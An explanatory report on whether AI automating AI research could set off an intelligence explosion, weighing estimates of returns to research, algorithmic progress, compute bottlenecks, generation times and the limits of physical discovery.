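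Anthropic's newest measure is closer to the share of tasks in the ceiling formula. The company divided its AI research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Tadepalli points out that outsiders cannot check the ratings because the company published the totals but not the list of tasks.

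If Claude did that 26% entirely by itself, at no cost, and helped with nothing else, the formula's ceiling would be about 2.2 times the original output, or 1.35 times if tasks cannot replace one another. One would therefore expect moderate gains at this stage, even if a very large acceleration comes later. With σ at 0.61, raising the automated share from 26% to 50% lifts the ceiling from about 2 to 6 times the original output, while raising it from 90% to 99% lifts it from about 370 to 134,000 times. Extrapolating the gains of 2025 and 2026 in a straight line could therefore greatly underestimate the effect of automating the last few tasks.

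The research tasks not yet automated may take longer to automate than the earlier ones. Companies automate what AI does well first, so the remaining work is increasingly what it does badly, such as choosing a research question or deciding whether to trust a surprising result.

Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to set the direction of research well, because setting direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, people who did nothing else could direct twenty times as many projects, even if extra work on other tasks could not make up for less direction. This holds only if a project done by an AI needs no more direction and checking than one done by a person. Today it often needs more, which is one reason review has become a bottleneck.

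The surveys and trials all compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they cannot show what AI would achieve without people. A researcher who is four times as productive with AI may still be indispensable. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents worked on their own and produced papers that the graders rejected. Although these experiments were small, they are more relevant to full automation than any productivity figure.

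If AI did learn to do every task, the ceiling would disappear, and the amount of research would depend on the number, speed and quality of the AIs. In Tadepalli's model, total research can never exceed the human staff plus the AI labour, so AI labour equal to a thousand times the staff would produce about a thousand times as much research. With λ at 0.5, progress would be only about 32 times as fast at first, and would then slow down or speed up depending on how quickly further improvements became harder to find.

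## Whether enough improvements to AI remain for the feedback loop to sustain itself

A huge AI workforce would speed up AI progress for long only if further improvements do not become too hard to find. If the stock of chips is fixed, this requires r, the returns to research, to stay above 1. Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above it.

### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If a program's efficiency doubles every year while the effort put into it doubles every two years, r is 2.

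*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes this method and several more elaborate ones, and applies them to Stockfish, an open-source chess program. The paper uses each version's rating to calculate how much less computing power it needs to match an older one, counting a gain of about 100 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. The resulting estimate of r is about 0.83, so a closed loop with the same returns would slow down.

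Estimates for AI itself are mostly higher. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared software doubling times with the growth of research inputs and estimated that r is between 1 and 4. Tadepalli lists their range alongside figures from Davidson and Thomas Houlden and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
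|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Software | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

All these figures depend on what counts as research effort. Erdil and colleagues note that for chess, research effort could include only the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group usually grows faster, which makes r look lower. Counting only people also leaves out the computing power they use for experiments.

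A second problem is that effort and efficiency have both grown at fairly steady rates, so the data can show r, the ratio of the exponents λ (which allows for duplicated work) and β (how quickly ideas become harder to find), but not each exponent separately. For American productivity, Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. They could not even rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity. The ratio is enough to tell whether the loop accelerates, but not how sharply. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last when λ is 1, and 94% as long when λ is 0.5.

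### How fast algorithms have improved

The usual figure for how quickly language models become more efficient comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a statistical model to about 230 systems released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. Efficiency therefore rose nearly threefold each year, and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

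Whitfill has argued that the total may be about ten times too high. Newer models tended to use both better methods and more compute, so a statistical comparison can attribute some of the effect of compute to the methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, avoided this problem by retraining old and new designs themselves. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year.

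Other estimates are higher because they cover the whole process of building a model, including improvements after the main training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold progress a year and a tenfold estimate that Ho published for Epoch AI in February 2026. They warn that the recent figures rest on weak data because companies have released little about the compute behind their models since 2024. Over five years, AI would become about 40 times as efficient at 2.1-fold annual progress and 100,000 times as efficient at tenfold.

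### Gains that came from scale

Even an accurate historical rate of improvement could mislead, because compute grew throughout the period, and the feedback loop has to work without additional compute.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and measured how much more compute training needed when they removed recent innovations one at a time. Most innovations made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. After allowing for better data and other untested changes, they put the total gain at small scale below 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year.

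Most of the remaining gain appeared only with more compute. When the team set a harder performance target, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. The team's extrapolation to 2023 compute budgets put it at 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text added a factor of 3.7. These two changes account for about ten of the nearly twelve doublings in efficiency the team could explain. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about a fifth of past gains.

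If this is right, part of the annual "algorithmic progress" came from buying chips, which made the same discovery more valuable each year. The same models would show rapid progress when measured against the LSTM, but might show none against an ordinary transformer.

Research on a fixed supply of chips could still achieve a lot. A company that still used LSTMs on 2023's chips would have made the whole 352-fold gain by switching architectures, without buying more chips. The feedback loop would need more discoveries of that size, and one in a decade is little evidence of how often they will occur. Such discoveries may also look unimpressive in small experiments, so a workforce short of compute could overlook them.

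Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers, expecting compute to keep growing, may have found methods that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Progress toward fixed performance targets has also been substantial. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 700-fold, or 2.5-fold a year.

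The results of Gundlach and colleagues also have limits. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated to far more compute than they tested. Nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers, so the measured gap between them may be too wide. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began to rely on reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length.

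### Gains that came from data

Some of the progress credited to algorithms may come from better training data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of it does, both from filtering internet text and from the material that companies spend large sums on for later stages of training. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, but they cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although one newer dataset's creators claimed a tenfold gain.

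This matters for the feedback loop because a dataset can be cleaned only once, and because more automated researchers on the same chips might not be able to replace the doctors and programmers whom companies pay to write training examples. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering text looks like a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the later stages of training, since AI could help design the tasks its successors practise on.

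### Easy gains that AI picks first

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. AI can reach every apple up to a certain height, so a large AI workforce quickly strips the lower branches. More pickers with the same reach then add almost nothing, and progress depends on how quickly new models can reach higher.

In METR's test on shortening a small model's training, AI competed with people only for the easy early gains, which is consistent with this pattern. A company that starts using AI to improve its training code may therefore see a burst of progress that is only weak evidence about the next ten doublings.

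The picture is less discouraging if AI's ability to find improvements rises quickly, because each new model can then find many that earlier models could not. Tadepalli objects that this picture assumes AI labour is abundant, and that for harder problems a company may not have enough chips to try every improvement its models could find.

### Whether the loop sustains itself today

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the loop would have to be, using one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the unit of improvement. A model that scores one point higher makes research somewhat more productive. Over time the extra research raises algorithmic efficiency, which raises the scores of later models. If the first point eventually leads to more than one further point, progress keeps accelerating without more staff or chips. In symbols:

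r × (proportional gain in research effort per point) × (points per proportional gain in efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1 and the last factor at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Each point must then raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, one point leads to about 0.56 of a point, then 0.32, then 0.18, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. The loop would more than double the effect of an outside improvement, but it would die out on its own. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points to average 15% per point.

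Several of these inputs are little better than guesses. The value of r is threefold annual algorithmic progress, based on models up to 2023, divided by an assumed threefold annual growth in research effort. The table varies only the rate of progress and keeps the same growth in effort.

| Algorithmic progress per year | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
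| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 scale) | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues' assumption) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (2025 estimate for the whole process) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for the whole process) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the figures in the last row, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself. But research effort may have grown more than threefold in 2026, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

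The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models' scores with the compute used to train them. This method assumes that better algorithms help in the same way as more compute, which is false if algorithmic gains depend on scale.

The 9% figure could be too high or too low. The fourfold gain behind it is probably an overestimate, and it measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. If people account for a third of the total, as one estimate of training costs suggests, 9% falls to about 3%. On the other hand, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the effect may have grown recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the gain would be 15% per point.

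The figure can also be estimated without surveys. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a gain of one point is worth 16% to 35% more copies of the same AI, but extra copies raise total research effort only in proportion to AI labour's share of it. If a point is worth 35% more copies, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending to reach the threshold. At 16%, even all of the spending would fall just short. No company publishes this share. It was probably small until recently, which supports the conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but the share could grow quickly.

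The test also leaves out the extra chips and data that a company can buy as better AI brings in revenue. In a fuller version of the model, Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can produce an acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. That acceleration would be slower because the chips have to be manufactured.

### Narrow progress

The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms, so Cunningham and colleagues set a separate condition for broad abilities. The loop must be strong enough to sustain itself and also make up for any decline in how much each further efficiency gain adds to broad ability.

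Suppose AI repeatedly halves the compute needed for training. If the freed compute no longer makes models much better at work where good training data are scarce, the loop could run faster each year with little effect on most of the economy. Mathematics and computational parts of chemistry might still advance rapidly. More fields could benefit if a narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, since that would help almost everywhere.

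Bottlenecks could also stall progress within AI research. If two steps of training use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new network designs. Yet a new network design produced most of the past gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, so AI may be least useful for the main source of past improvement.

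### Whether recent trends would sustain it

Tadepalli asks in October 2026 whether the loop would take off if recent trends continued. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. The loop takes off only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if only the share of tasks rises, an AI company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

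Each condition takes the form of a return that has to exceed 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = (k × s × growth of the time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Here s is the share of time-horizon growth that comes from software, and σ measures how easily research tasks can replace one another. The remaining input, k, describes how much research work is in very long tasks. With Tadepalli's value for k, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.

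| Input | Main value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | Four studies, which disagree widely |
| Growth of research effort | 2.4-fold a year | Staff numbers at leading companies since late 2022 |
| Growth of the time horizon | One doubling every 131 days | METR's tasks since 2023 |
| s | 46% | An estimate that separates software from compute |
| k | 1.31 | 15 METR tasks that take people more than four hours |
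| σ | 0.61 | Epoch AI's model of automation |

The efficiency return comes out at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the capability return at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, only the capability return in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

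Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and the main estimate of the return, 1.07, is only just above the threshold. Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth gives half its weight to a study of how much the cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test fell between April 2024 and November 2025, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Using that study alone would give a return of about 1.4, while using only the part of the gain reported by Gundlach and colleagues that does not depend on scale would give about 0.1. If research effort includes compute for experiments, the return falls to 0.8.

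An "explosion" here can also be quite mild. If r is 1.07, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about eight years, compared with ten under steady exponential growth. Many of the simulations that count as explosions would therefore not produce centuries of progress in a few years.

The model puts no limit on compute for experiments, which may be its largest omission. Tadepalli acknowledges this and describes the model as a theory of what AI labour can contribute. The model also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it cannot describe fully automated research. In the model, AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a gain in efficiency, so the model could be too pessimistic.

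The capability return also treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, but choosing what to study may take a researcher an afternoon and still be among the last tasks that AI learns to do. The value of k is based on 15 long tasks, which are too few to show how research work divides up, and a computer can score all of them.

Naam found that the time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks has grown far more slowly than METR's trend. If the horizon took more than about 15 months to double, and Tadepalli's other values stayed the same, the capability return would fall below 1. A few months of data cannot establish that growth has slowed this much, but they suggest that the condition Tadepalli found easier to meet is less secure than a return of 3.45 implies.

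### Why the answers differ, and what would settle them

Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself, while Tadepalli finds roughly even results. Their estimates of the returns to research are nearly the same, at 1 and 1.07. Their conclusions differ mainly because Cunningham and colleagues estimate what AI adds to research now, when people still do much of it, and Tadepalli calculates where the process leads if AI keeps taking over tasks at the recent rate. Both could be right, since a loop that is too weak today may strengthen as people do less of the work.

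Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related threshold in a different way, by comparing the extra research productivity that an improvement brings with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In his model, more money, staff or chips can speed up progress without strengthening the loop. A company could therefore advance very quickly even though its loop could not sustain itself. Crossing the threshold could also go unnoticed, because the first rounds of growth would look like ordinary acceleration. The loop can also fall back below the threshold as research gets harder.

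Burtsev also shows that looking at one company may understate the effect. Suppose each of two companies gets back 0.6 units of improvement from every unit it makes, and another 0.5 reaches its rival through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither company could sustain the loop alone, but the two together could, because each unit leads to 1.1 more between them. The calculation for Anthropic's models leaves out these exchanges.

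The most useful measurement would be how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving in the leading companies' models. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate would also settle the largest unknown in the table of thresholds for Cunningham and colleagues' test.

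A company could measure improvements in AI training by retraining models to the same level of performance each year and recording how much compute this took. It would have to do this at several scales, to separate lasting improvements from those that only help with more chips, and keep the data the same in some runs. It would also have to publish how much staff time, AI labour and experimental compute went into the improvements. Even then, it would be hard to tell which of these inputs mattered, because all of them have grown.

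Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute, possibly using AI instead of extra staff to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, though their answers could be as unreliable as other self-reports.

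## How short each round of AI improvement can become

The returns to research determine whether each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, but not how soon a doubling can come. Each round of improvement requires time to find an idea, test it, and train or modify a model before the improved AI can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and argues that singular growth depends more on shortening it than on increasing the gain from each round.

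The research equation is smooth and contains no generation time, so every small improvement in it starts producing further improvements at once. In a real company, an idea found halfway through a training run may not help until the next model is ready. Smooth equations work well when the delay is short. In Ord's example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, but rounds of AI research can last months.

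The equation dA/dt = A² shows how much the delay matters. Starting from A = 1, the smooth version reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the gain arrives only at the end of each unit, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after five units. That is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date. (Ord's r is the exponent in such equations, not the returns to research. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, his r is 1.5, while the returns to research are 2.)

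### Ord's theorem

Rounds can also get shorter over time, so Ord lets each one have its own length. If T_n is the length of the nth round and ΔA_n is its gain, growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

- T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … grows without limit.

If the total length of the rounds is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the total gain is finite, even infinitely many rounds cannot raise A by more than that total. But if the total length is finite and the total gain is infinite, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date and raise A past every level.

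Both conditions must hold for growth to be singular. Suppose the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their total length grows without limit, so growth is never singular, however large the gains. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is finite, and growth is singular even if the gains shrink to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But this total is about 101 years, so singular growth need not come soon.

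In 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used the same example of AIs that keep doubling the speed of their own chips. The rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, so the series ends after four years. The table compares this with two other cases, one where every round takes at least one month and one where every round takes at least six months.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with one-month minimum | Speed with six-month minimum |
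|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 times | 16 times |
| 5 years | no value | about 260,000 times | 64 times |
| 6 years | no value | about 1 billion times | 256 times |

With a one-month minimum, growth is still extremely fast but never reaches a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that Solomonoff's argument holds even if speeds do not double with each generation. The rounds shorten quickly enough if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

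Acceleration alone is therefore not a sign of singular growth. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but would not approach infinity by any fixed date. No finite series of measurements can prove that growth is singular or rule it out, because the theorem is about all later rounds. Even a precise finding that the returns to research are above 1 today would only be evidence for singular growth. Ord suggests that leading companies might have to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning.

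### Phases and ceilings

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of each round can get arbitrarily close to zero, and he expects an explosion to pass through several phases. At first, AI ability grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

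The fast exponential phase depends on his assumption that each round multiplies ability by the same factor. In the research equation, with rounds of fixed length, this happens when λ equals β. If β is larger than λ, each round brings a smaller percentage gain than the last, and growth starts slowing as soon as the rounds stop getting shorter. If β is smaller, growth can keep accelerating for a while after that point, but it cannot reach a singularity.

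Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- Intelligence itself may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn new facts, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- Resources are limited. The solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm.
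- Training data lack much of what people know, particularly knowledge that is hard to put into words.
- The process may stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

An explosion could stop at any of these, so it need not end with a machine that approaches perfect rationality. Two explosions that start at different points could also end at different levels. Ord also warns that an explosion could be dangerous without being singular. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, a decade of progress would take one year.

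### What sets the shortest round

An AI can already redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Ord expects gains from this to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving the main training run takes months, building a new chip factory takes years, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips, takes decades.

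The training run is the most obvious delay in the software loop. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2024 training run for GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days. But Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that past algorithmic progress made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so both might keep getting faster during an intelligence explosion.

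Companies can use such gains to shorten each round or to make a larger improvement in it. If efficiency doubles four times, a model that took 100 days to train takes about six. But a company that uses the gain to train a more capable model on the same chips may still need the full 100 days. So far, companies have mostly wanted better models.

Tom Davidson estimated the effect of this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note. He concludes that retraining would slow an explosion but that progress would still accelerate. In his spreadsheet model, if the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the other inputs are very extreme. If the first run takes 30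 days, the explosion takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months. These figures still allow rapid progress, but they count against the scenario of weeks or hours that Yudkowsky once described.

Even without retraining, some tests have to finish before anyone knows what to try next. If an improvement requires ten such tests in a row and each takes three days, it takes at least a month, no matter how many researchers work on it or how fast they think. The standard model has no such limit. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that, under this model, a sudden huge increase in researchers would bring almost immediate infinite progress. Ho and Whitfill consider that implausible, even with infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford. They mention an alternative model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which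 the current quality of the software limits how much extra research can achieve at once. That model is harder to estimate from data.

Researchers can shorten a test by making it smaller, and they can run many independent tests at once if they have enough chips. How much these methods can shorten a round depends on how much compute good tests need.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Suppose a company suddenly has a thousand times as many artificial researchers but no more chips for experiments. Progress can speed up enormously if the researchers can replace most experiments with careful thought, but if every idea needs a large test, most ideas will have to wait for chips.

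In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure which description is more accurate. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between research labour and compute instead of between research tasks. If σ is above 1, more researchers can keep progress accelerating with a fixed amount of compute, as long as λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute caps research effort, and an explosion is possible in their model only if ideas become easier to find as technology advances. They find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then already cause an explosion.

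They estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more compute per employee. A strong response suggests that compute can easily replace labour, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, well above 1.

But frontier models also grew, so a near-frontier experiment needed more and more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore make a second estimate that counts the near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw compute. This estimate puts σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

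The companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute, and the two results differ because they use different units for its price. The price per calculation fell sharply, which makes it look as if the companies were switching to the cheaper input. But the price per near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and a company that spends a growing share of its budget on something as its price rises probably cannot easily do without it.

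The data are too weak to decide between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute at all four companies, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. When they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from above the threshold (2.58) to below it (0.89).

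The one-third figure also looks doubtful as a measure of how much compute went to experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, generating synthetic data, basic research and other work. OpenAI's accounts separate "training" from "research", but outsiders don't know how OpenAI draws the line, and much of what it calls training may be experimentation. A constant error in the ratio would not change Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but a shift in the ratio over the years would.

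Epoch AI's finding shows that experiments are a major expense, and a company presumably would not pay for them if cheaper thinking worked as well. But it is little evidence of how many experiments much better researchers would run. They might need far fewer, or they might have so many good ideas that they wanted more.

### The middle case

Ho and Whitfill also consider the case in which σ is exactly 1. Extra researchers then always help, but the fixed amount of compute reduces their effect. To account for this, the returns to research have to be multiplied by labour's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at about one-third. Their central estimates fall from 1.26 to about 0.42 for computer vision and from 1.89 to about 0.63 for language models. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending and staff falls from about 0.96 to 0.32. All three corrected estimates are below 1,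 so the loop would die out.

This is a serious problem for Chan and colleagues' argument, which relies on the uncorrected estimates. However, the correction assumes that the share of money companies now spend on compute would stay the same if a vast AI workforce did the research.

Software progress can accelerate greatly even if there is a limit to how much extra research effort can speed it up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers a standard formula with σ at about 0.83, under which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30 times. That limit would rule out singular growth from the extra labour, but a century of progress would take a little over three years if improvements did not become harder to find.

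### Smaller tests and better choices

People who doubt that compute will be a bottleneck have three main replies. One is that better researchers would waste fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. This could save a lot of compute if most experiments now fail for reasons that a more capable researcher could foresee, but the saving can't exceed the compute that wasted experiments now use.

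Another reply is that small experiments can predict large-scale results. If a test at one-thousandth of full scale is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu model this possibility and show that a constant advantage of this kind speeds up progress but does not change whether an explosion occurs. To keep the loop going, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests. Some discoveries may be hard to predict this way. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the transformer's advantage appears only at larger scales.

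The last reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers and twice as many tests at a given level of performance. Both inputs then grow together, and the loop accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, even if researchers cannot replace compute at all. This reply works only if tests at a fixed level of performance remain useful. If researchers must test each new idea in a full-sized training run on the best current model, more efficient software improves the tested model but does not increase the number of tests.

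In practice, AI companies will also have more chips. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025 at about $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for all compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A shortage of experiments might therefore stop the software loop but not the slower loop that depends on buying more chips.

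### Experiments that would decide it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and historical data. They think experiments are now the best way to make progress, and they propose three kinds.

The most direct test is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how many improvements each group finds. If groups with little compute do almost as well, compute is a weak bottleneck. Random assignment matters because successful teams usually attract both talented people and more chips, so one cannot separate the two effects using ordinary company records. To learn about σ, the experiment would also have to vary the amount of research labour, as in the version Cunningham and colleagues suggested a year later.

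A second kind would test how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. The third would measure how much past software progress came from better data, by training models with old and new algorithms on old and new datasets. If most of that progress came from better data, an explosion from algorithms alone becomes less likely.

Ho and Whitfill doubt that these experiments would fully settle the question. Testing whether an innovation works at the frontier requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. The experiments would also measure today's researchers at today's scale, while the dispute is about a workforce that might be thousands of times as large. As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck of unknown strength.

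### How fast and how large an explosion might be

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to combine several of these uncertainties in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that AI has fully automated AI research and that the amount of compute stays fixed. Their simulations vary how much automation initially speeds up software progress, how high the returns to research are, and how far software can improve.

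They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. A "year of progress" means a year at recent rates, including the contribution of additional chips. Even the less likely outcome is a decade of progress rather than centuries, and it covers only AI.

The estimate is least certain at its upper end. The project interviewed people about how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, and asked reviewers to check the results. In the discussion below the post, one of the paper's authors agrees that the true uncertainty about this limit is much wider than the range used in the simulations, and that a wider range would assign more probability to really dramatic explosions.

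## How many physical discoveries remain

An explosion in AI software would transform energy, materials or medicine only if those fields still have enough to discover. People often confuse the question of whether nature has undiscovered fundamental laws that would matter for technology with the question of whether the known laws allow many technologies that nobody has found.

The singularity view requires only that the known laws of physics allow many more technologies, not that new laws be discovered. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated from familiar physics that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, while gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives this example and Arthur C. Clarke's plan for communication satellites, but acknowledges selecting successful predictions.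 Clarke's plan preceded the satellites by about 19 years. An unknown law could allow further technologies, as quantum mechanics did with the transistor.

### Known laws and unknown consequences

The physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. If an unknown particle interacted with atoms strongly enough to affect a machine or a living body, collisions between ordinary particles should also produce it, and accelerators would have detected it by now. Any undiscovered particle must therefore be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly connected to ordinary matter to have such an effect. Carroll accepts that physics is unfinished, since dark matter and the origin of the universe are still unexplained.

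A related reason is that large objects behave in much the same way whatever happens at extremely small scales. *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) points out that nobody needs quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds nuclei together, to build a bridge. This also makes any deeper theory hard to find, because physics at those small scales leaves so few traces at scales people can observe.

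*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions the assumption that small things completely determine large ones. People learned this from ordinary objects, such as cloth made of threads, and then found that it also worked for atoms, but it may not hold at the far smaller scales of particle physics. If large systems do follow some laws of their own, there is more left to discover, so this objection to Carroll does not support the case that few discoveries remain.

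The science journalist John Horgan argued more broadly in *The End of Science* (1996) that scientists can discover evolution, the double helix or quantum mechanics only once, and that mostly details and untestable speculation remain. He was writing about pure science and expected applied science to continue for a long time. Even if he and Carroll are both right, they have shown only that few new laws are likely to matter for technology.

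Knowing the laws is also very different from knowing what they allow. *Future Summary*, a 2001 overview of particle physics, proposes renaming the Standard Model the "Theory of Matter", but says physicists can directly calculate its consequences only in special, simple cases. In 1986, two researchers at IBM found ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than anyone had expected. By then, physicists had known the laws governing electrons for about sixty years, yet they still disagree today about how these materials work.

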